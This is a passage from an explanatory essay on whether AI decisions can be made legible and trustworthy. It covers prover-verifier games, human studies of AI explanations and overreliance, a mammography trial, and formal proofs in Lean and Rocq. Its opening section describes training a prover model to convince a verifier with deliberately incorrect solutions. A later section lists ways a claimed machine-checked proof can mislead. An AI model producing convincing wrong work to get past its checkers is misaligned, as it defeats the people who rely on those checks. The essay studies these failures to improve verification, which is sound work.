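The study of R1's traces compared ready-made texts, so it did not show what happens to a model's own reasoning when developers reward only accuracy. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained language models on school mathematics and rewarded them only for correct answers. The models became more accurate, but people checking their solutions under a time limit made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models.

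To address this, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, sometimes with correct solutions and sometimes with incorrect ones. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people found the prover's honest solutions easier to check. But accuracy rose only about half as much as when the model was trained for correct answers alone, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

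When DeepSeek trained R1 to stop mixing English and Chinese in its traces, performance fell slightly, less than in the previous case. Both cases support the claim that training for accuracy alone can make reasoning harder to follow, though neither shows that it must.

Later researchers have tried to avoid this loss of performance by having one model find the answer and another rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. This suits mathematics, where a valid solution proves its answer however the first model found it. It would be less useful to our applicant, because a well-written case for refusing her would not show why the first model refused her.

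### Measuring the cost for each task

Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

A lender could easily follow the weaker rule by training an additive model, a small tree and a foundation model on its old loans, then testing all three on loans left out of the training data. If the difference in performance was smaller than the uncertainty in the test, the lender would have no good reason to use the less legible model. If the foundation model was clearly better, the lender would know how many more wrong decisions the legible models made, and could weigh those against the applicants' interest in a reason they could contest.

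A phone company could run the same kind of comparison, but would have to repeat it for each policy, because readable rules lowered performance by 8.6 points in one of the tasks above and not at all in the other. It would also have to decide how much reward to give up for fewer missed targets.

Nobody has a fully legible model that handles open-ended language work, such as writing and answering questions, as well as the best neural networks, so there is no equivalent to compare them with. Developers can measure how much performance a network loses when its text is made easier to read, but the network itself remains a black box.

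## Do explanations in familiar terms help people know when to trust an AI?

Suppose the lender chooses a model its loan officers can follow and adds a short explanation to every recommendation. The officers say they like the explanations and trust the model more. The lender still doesn't know whether the officers now overrule the model when it is wrong.

Liking an explanation, understanding the model and trusting it are different things. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do, and they usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice, so researchers measure reliance by watching what people do with right and wrong recommendations. The students who preferred explanations that named a precondition, and the readers who rated R1's traces, told researchers only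 what they thought of the text.

Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, the officers accept 70 per cent of both its right and its wrong recommendations. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of both. They report more trust, but they also accept more errors, 18 instead of 14. The table compares this with two other possibilities. The decisions are yes or no, so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

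| What officers accept | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of everything | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62 |
| 90% of everything | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| Everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| 90% of right and 30% of wrong recommendations | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 |

The explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 62 to 74, but the officers have become no better at spotting errors, and the lender would get better results by letting the model decide alone. Officers can do better than the model only if they accept right recommendations more often than wrong ones, as in the last row.

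*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Explanations that merely persuade people could produce that correlation just as well as explanations that expose errors, so measuring trust alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Trust can also change without any visible change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a language model's answers about research papers to evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model than when they used an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. One suggested reason is that people trusted the new interface, which offset their doubts about the model. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a small change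 in reliance.

### A transparent model of apartment prices

The best-known experiments on transparent models used very familiar terms. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two features or eight, such as the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone on almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

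In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. This mattered because, on ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better to copy the model than to adjust its estimates.

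The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, having used the weights to find one the model would misprice. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't, even though the weights showed its cause. A second experiment, with lower prices typical of the whole country, gave much the same results.

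The difference disappeared when participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model. It also disappeared when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers therefore suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model had also just guessed its inflated prediction and written it down, which may have influenced their own estimate.

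Transparency therefore doesn't always make people worse at catching errors, but it didn't make them better in any of the four experiments. The participants were members of the public, and the weights described the whole model without showing what was odd about a particular apartment. An explanation of a single case might direct people's attention better.

### When people and the AI are equally good

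Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of single cases. They had noticed that earlier studies reporting a benefit used an AI far more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Any explanation that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their score with its help, as in the second row of the table above.

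They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from an American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, which either highlighted words in a review or gave a short plain-English argument for an answer.

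On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person wrote or selected them.

On beer reviews and logic questions, the overall scores hide two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations made people more accurate even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were obvious to most people.

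The researchers also tried giving the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with doubtful recommendations, but not significantly more accurate. Someone who suspects a recommendation is wrong still has to work out the right answer.

### The cost of checking

People may accept a wrong recommendation because checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). They define overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. In the example above, overreliance rose from 70 to 90 per cent.

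Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In small mazes, the highlighted route did not reduce overreliance, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. The researchers expected it to help in medium-sized mazes, but it did not. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which were on a 50 × 50 grid. Writing out the same route as "left, up, right" did not help, even though the words were familiar, because following them across the maze took too much effort. When the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, no participants accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw that version.

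Overreliance was also lower when participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent. This supports the researchers' view that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, and that overreliance is not inevitable.

People may have a reason to avoid an explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers. They willingly used the AI's predictions, but when their financial incentives conflicted with fairness, they avoided explanations that might have revealed a problem.

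A maze is an unusually favourable case for explanation because a route to the exit proves that the answer is right. No list of reasons can prove that an applicant will default. A loan officer can check whether our applicant missed a payment, but even if that reason is true, the recommendation may be wrong.

### What reviews of the evidence find

More recent reviews confirm that explanations add little on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received AI recommendations with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received recommendations alone. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the smaller gain would be 0.9 percentage points.

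Even this may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but in those with a low risk it was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Haag also found no significant difference between attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals. The review measured accuracy, so it cannot show whether explanations reduced overreliance, but it gives a lender little reason to expect that adding explanations alone will improve decisions.

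Even if explanations don't help on average, they may help when people can learn from feedback on which answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to the better of the two working alone. A typical study gave participants about 30 cases and never told them which answers were right. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better.

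The positive figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, and the participants did just as well without explanations.

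Lenders get slow and incomplete feedback in any case. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and will never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Explanations might also help people judge their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could hand over any of a series of predictions to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging how well they could do the task themselves, so they delegated more often and with better results. The explanation may have worked because the experts did not have to find an error in a separate explanation for each case.

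### Explanations from language models

Language models explain their answers in fluent, ordinary English even when the answers are wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these explanations affect people's reliance on the answers. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with a language model's answer, and half of the answers were right. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

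| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although people opened a source only about a quarter of the time. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they provide weak support.

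Some explanations did expose errors. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and participants accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with no explanation. The mistakes were easy to see, as with the blue line in the maze. Newer models may contradict themselves less often, which would leave users with fewer such warnings.

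These explanations argued for an answer without necessarily describing how the model reached it, but they could still help people judge that answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Jingyi Sun (2026) treats usefulness as a third quality of explanations, alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations affect trust when people cannot verify an answer, as is often the case. Both reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to trust wrong answers than if they had seen no explanation. Traces helped people recognise right answers mainly because they raised confidence in all answers. With dual explanations, which present both sides, people remained fairly good at recognising both right and wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues had less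 success with a similar idea, so the value of dual explanations may depend on the task.

A field experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond quiz questions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues had 72 experts and 156 other people screen 48 proposals for improving health. Some received only recommendations from GPT-4, and others also received written reasons. The reasons made people more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their choices.

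### Simplifying symbolic explanations

None of these experiments tested a system that reasons in symbols. Such a system can print every rule it used, as MYCIN did, but a full list may contain more than people can use. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways of shortening the list.

One of their examples is a program that classifies flowers. A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or mud. The full explanation for one flower might list the spiky leaves, the large head and the fact that it grows in water. The researchers can simplify this in two ways:

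- Removal: if every flower in the set has spiky leaves, leave them out, because they don't distinguish one flower from another.
- Clustering: replace "grows in water" with "grows in water or mud", because both lead to the same conclusion.

A simplification has to preserve the program's conclusions for every case in a chosen set. If P stands for the rules, F for the facts of a case, AS for the conclusions that follow (the "answer sets") and m for the simplification, the condition is

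m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)).

In words, simplifying the conclusions must give the same result as simplifying the rules and facts first and then drawing conclusions.

This guarantee covers only the chosen cases. Suppose a lender requires borrowers to have a job, and everyone in its sample has one. Removal would drop employment from the explanations. A borrower who later lost her job could not tell from her letter that this could affect her next application.

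In the experiment, participants learned about imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each, they saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. One group saw full explanations, one saw clustered explanations, one saw explanations with details removed, and one saw explanations simplified in both ways.

People who saw clustered explanations classified the new cases significantly more accurately than those who saw full ones, whether or not the researchers had also removed details. Removing details without clustering did not significantly improve accuracy. People who saw explanations simplified in both ways also answered faster than those who saw full or only clustered explanations. The researchers treat answer time as a measure of mental effort and conclude that removing details reduced that effort. This is plausible, since people answered clustered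 explanations faster when details were also removed, but the paper reports no significant gain in speed from removing details alone.

The evidence is fairly weak. The overall effect on accuracy only just reached statistical significance, and the groups were uneven, with 15 people in the removal group and 44 in the group that saw both simplifications. The group sizes add up to 97, but the paper gives a total of 99.

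Participants who saw simplified explanations were not significantly more confident and did not rate the explanations as more useful. This is another reason not to judge explanations by people's opinions of them. The experiment showed that grouping symbols can help people learn a rule, but it provides no direct evidence about trust or reliance because participants had no AI recommendation to accept or reject.

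### Inspecting and correcting concepts

Concept bottleneck models allow a more direct test because people can check the concepts behind a recommendation and correct any that are wrong. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) compared people who could make these corrections with people who couldn't, and measured trust as agreement with the model.

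Experts who could not change concepts agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time, 11 points above its accuracy on the same cases. Experts who could change them agreed with its original prediction 66 per cent of the time, 4 points below its accuracy, and made more accurate decisions.

A person can agree with a model as often as it is right and still not rely on it appropriately. For example, if a model is right in 70 of 100 cases, someone who accepts 70 of its answers at random will accept about 21 of its 30 errors. The experts' higher accuracy is better evidence that correcting concepts helped them.

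The results for lay people were less encouraging. Concept explanations alone increased their agreement with the model and their accuracy. Changing concepts increased their agreement further, but increased accuracy only for those using a less accurate model. The researchers suggest that experts treated the model as a second opinion, whereas lay people may have followed it when unsure. People who correct a model's concepts may also feel that its answer is partly their own, though the study did not establish this.

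*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) calls the existing evidence for concept-based explanations very limited. It reports two more studies, with 705 participants in total, on how inspecting and correcting concepts affects reliance, confidence and trust. The findings suggest that people may lose some trust in a model when it detects concepts inaccurately. That would be sensible, because such mistakes are a reason to doubt the model's recommendation. But a model with leakage can get every visible concept right and still use information that the user cannot see.

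### What a loan officer would need

Taken together, the experiments suggest that an explanation is most likely to help an officer under these conditions:

- Checking the explanation takes much less work than assessing the application from scratch. An officer can look up a missed payment in seconds, but may need to call an employer about "unsteady work".
- When the model is wrong, the explanation is usually wrong in a way the officer can see. A false claim about the applicant's job would meet this condition, but a true statement about her debts would not reveal that the model had overestimated their importance.
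- The officer knows something relevant that the model has missed, such as that the applicant's employer recently changed its name.
- The officer has the time and motivation to check. A bonus for processing more applications would work against this.

Forming an opinion before seeing the recommendation and getting feedback afterwards may also help, but the evidence for both is less direct.

Shared symbols could help with the first two conditions, because people can compare a familiar statement with what they know. But the experiments do not isolate the effect of sharing a vocabulary. The maze studies varied how much effort checking took, the apartment studies varied whether people saw the weights, and the study of symbolic explanations varied how detailed the explanations were. In the concept studies, people who could make corrections also had more to do, which may have made them think harder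 about each case.

A lender could test this more directly by giving four groups of officers the same recommendations from the same model. The first group would see only a confidence score. The second would also see faithful reasons in terms the officers already used, and the third would see the same reasons in unfamiliar terms with definitions. The fourth would see reasons in familiar terms that sounded convincing but had played no part in the model's decisions. The lender would then count how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepted. If officers who saw the false reasons accepted as many wrong recommendations as those who saw the faithful ones, the familiar terms would not have helped them tell when to trust the model.

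Such a test would still leave out the applicant, who can contest the model's decision but not overrule it. The experiments above measured how well people used an AI's advice, not whether people the AI had refused contested the refusals that were worth contesting.

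## Can trust rest on testing or proof instead of explanation?

If explanations seldom help loan officers spot a model's mistakes, the lender might do better to collect evidence that the model works. People often trust things they can't explain. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

### Treatments without a known mechanism

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used cases like lithium to argue that hospitals should not insist on AI they can explain. Doctors have prescribed lithium for half a century because it stabilises patients' moods, although researchers still aren't sure why it works.

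London accepts that we should expect explanations from a structural engineer, who knows enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Medical theories are much less complete, so the explanation of a treatment is often less reliable than the evidence that it works. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, doctors expected large doses of beta-carotene to help people at high risk of lung cancer, but those who took it developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group.

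London therefore wants hospitals to judge an AI system mainly by its accuracy compared with the alternatives. A simpler model that misses more cancers harms patients, however easy it is to follow. But he also wants strict limits on use. Regulators would approve a system for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. They would first require tests on data from several places and trials comparing it with existing care. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy.

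He also warns that a legible model can tempt people to misuse it. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could adjust the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was right about patients who received the usual care. Using its predictions to decide who needed intensive care would be a mistake, and readable weights would not make that use safe.

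### Changed conditions, individual patients and disputes

The asthma case also shows a weakness in relying on tests. If a hospital started sending asthma patients home because of their low scores, more of them would die and the scores would become wrong. Tests on the old records could not have revealed this danger, but a doctor who knew that asthma was lowering the scores could have foreseen it. Drugs have a similar problem, since patients in a clinic often differs from those in the trial. Software has the further problem that companies keep updating it, while a drug like lithium stays the same.

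Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that even if an AI system is reliable, doctors who can't explain its decisions to patients give them less effective and less respectful care. He would allow black boxes only for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose results the doctor can confirm independently.

The comparison between black-box models and lithium is weaker than it looks. A doctor can't explain how lithium works, but can tell a patient she is getting it because she has a certain diagnosis and the drug helped people with that diagnosis in trials. If a black-box model recommends the drug for her, the doctor may not know why.

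Explanations matter even more when a decision is in dispute. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts London's point that uncertainty pervades medicine but argues that accuracy is not enough when hospitals allocate scarce resources, because fair procedures require explanations. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses disputes over withdrawing treatment. These often arise because doctors have not made clear whether they are stopping treatment because it would not work or because it is being rationed. An accurate prediction that the patient will die does not show which reason applies. The paper also considers the reply that greater accuracy might make up for the lack of transparency.

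A loan refusal is more like these disputes than like a prescription. A patient and her doctor usually want the same result, so evidence that a treatment works is enough for both of them. But the lender's evidence that its model reduces defaults gives the applicant no reason to think the model treated her fairly.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A recent trial shows how much testing can establish. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

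| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI therefore found a larger share of the cancers without more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' workload. The result in the last row is less certain. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, which they narrowly did.

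Because the women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, the two groups should have been alike in other respects. The researchers could therefore attribute the better detection to the AI-supported procedure without knowing how the AI analysed a mammogram.

The result applies to that procedure as a whole, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from helping radiologists read them, or whether the AI could work without radiologists. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, so a later version would need its own evidence. The trial also does not explain why the system rated one woman's mammogram as suspicious and not another's. Even with AI, screening missed about one cancer in five, and a woman with a clear result can't learn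 from these percentages whether she has a cancer that was missed.

Most women could reasonably accept AI-supported screening on this evidence. If screening finds something suspicious, doctors can do further tests, such as a biopsy, that don't depend on the AI's reasons. Missed cancers often cause symptoms later, so the researchers could count them.

A lender could also run a randomised trial by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejected and accepting the losses. That would give the lender a good estimate of how often the model was wrong, but our applicant still wouldn't know whether it was wrong about her.

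### Proving something about every case

Testing covers only a sample of cases, but a proof can cover all of them. Suppose the lender wants to be sure that missing another payment never lowers anyone's risk score. In the toy network, another missed payment changes the sum behind the score by 0.25, 0.45, 0 or −0.2, depending on which of the network's four formulas applies.

The negative number means the property is false. It fails for people like the man who earned £60,000 and owed £5,000, so a test on applicants with low incomes and heavy debts might never have revealed the problem. If the engineers set unit B's weight for missed payments to zero, the four changes would be 0.45, 0.45, 0 and 0. Since none of them is negative, the lender would have proved the property for every possible applicant without explaining any decision.

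### How Lean checks a proof

Most useful proofs about software, and many in mathematics, are too long for people to check reliably. Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses, comes with a program that checks them. This three-line example proves that the lender's second rule leads to a refusal:

```
theorem refused (HeavyDebts Refuse : Prop)
  (rule2 : HeavyDebts → Refuse) (fact : HeavyDebts) :
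  Refuse := rule2 fact
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two statements, which Lean calls propositions. The second line contains two assumptions, the rule that the lender refuses the applicant if she has heavy debts and the fact that she has them. The third line gives the conclusion, "Refuse", and then its proof, which applies the rule to the fact.

Lean treats the rule as a way to turn a proof of "HeavyDebts" into a proof of "Refuse". A small program called the kernel checks that "fact" is a proof of "HeavyDebts" and that the result proves the stated conclusion. If someone replaced "fact" with a proof that the applicant had missed a payment, the kernel would reject it.

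Long proofs consist of many small steps that the kernel can check in a similar way. Someone who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to trust the proof's author or follow the argument. But the kernel's check doesn't depend on what the names mean. If we replaced "HeavyDebts" with "Capricorn" throughout, the proof would still pass. People have to decide whether the rule is fair and whether the applicant's debts are heavy.

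### A proof of 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) recounts that Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. In August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean version in 11 days, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

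A claim that Lean has checked a proof can still mislead in several ways. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, add an assumption that makes the theorem easy, or prove a slightly different statement from the one people care about. The kernel could also contain a bug. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team guarded against each of these:

- They set up the final build to fail if it found a "sorry" or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.
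- A separate tool compared the theorem with a reference statement and ran the whole proof through the kernel again.
- A second kernel, which other programmers had written independently in another language, also accepted every step.

Mathematicians who want to know whether the theorem is true therefore need to read only one line instead of 13 million. They would learn little from the rest about why it is true. Claude judged the proof "not readable as mathematics", partly because the team removed the agents' notes before publication. About two in five theorem statements in its files repeat a statement from another file word for word. The proof's unreadability matters less because it follows the argument of Wiles and his collaborator Richard Taylor, which specialists already understood.

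OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026 with a Lean version, had no such predecessor. It implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Lean could confirm that the construction works, but experts have to study it to understand why.

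### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Similar methods can show that software is safe. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) argues that programmers need these methods more now because AI agents write programs that people do not fully understand.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are collections of code that other programs use, for example to read compressed files. These came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, a method called fuzzing.

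Fuzzing can't try every possible input. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> inputs of just ten bytes, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 38 million years. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes a project that automatically turned existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the tested program crash.

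The proofs came to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the program's memory. These bugs are useful evidence even for someone who never looks at a proof.

### Somebody has to read the specification

A proof guarantees only the claim it proves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the no-crash proofs apply to particular entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library, and to a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. The proofs don't cover larger inputs or other parts of the libraries. Most laptops and servers use other processors, and x86, a common type, is harder to model. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's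 and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover the whole run of an x86 program of a common kind.

A program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could meet a specification that only rules out crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard. This is a much stronger result than proving that a program never crashes, but somebody still had to choose the standard and express it in formal terms.

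Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but a case involving a different version of zlib supports their argument. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing that version, which had been verified in Lean, and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that runs Lean programs. The proof did not cover the runtime. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

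Reading a specification can still be far less work than reading a proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one file in the release lists the main statements, so a reader checking their translation into Lean examines 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

Shared symbols are useful here because people can use them to state what they want, and the machine can then use any method, provided a checker can confirm the result. This works when people can define exactly what they want. The lender can specify that missing a payment must never lower a risk score, but it can't prove that the model refuses only people who would default, because that depends on illnesses and job losses that haven't happened yet. The lender would also struggle to write a formal definition of "unsteady work" that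 all applicants and officers would accept.

### Is a correct answer enough?

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced its result about the Navier-Stokes equations.

The medallists accept that AI can now solve important open problems. They object that AI companies measure progress by the number of problems solved, while mathematicians solve problems to gain "conceptual understanding and insight", in the declaration's words (quoted in Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, gives a fuller account of the argument. A famous problem is a landmark because solving it has usually required a new idea, which mathematicians then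 discuss and simplify until students can learn it. This may take decades. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage the conditions in which such ideas develop. They also object that companies have rushed out solutions without identifying what is new in them or crediting earlier work.

The view that mathematics aims at understanding is much older than these AI systems. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994, "What we are producing is human understanding." A Lean proof can give people an excellent reason to believe a theorem without adding to their understanding of it.

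Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that people's idea of understanding has changed before. For example, people took decades and thousands of pages to prove the classification of finite simple groups, and no one mathematician can fully absorb the proof. Nguyen expects that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI system's output, and he doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw.

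The classification is a good precedent for trusting a proof that no one person fully understands, but a weaker one for trusting a proof without human authors, because the many mathematicians who wrote the classification each understood their own part. With an AI-generated proof, people may have to start working to understand it after they know the answer, and the medallists doubt that the companies' pace leaves enough time for that work.
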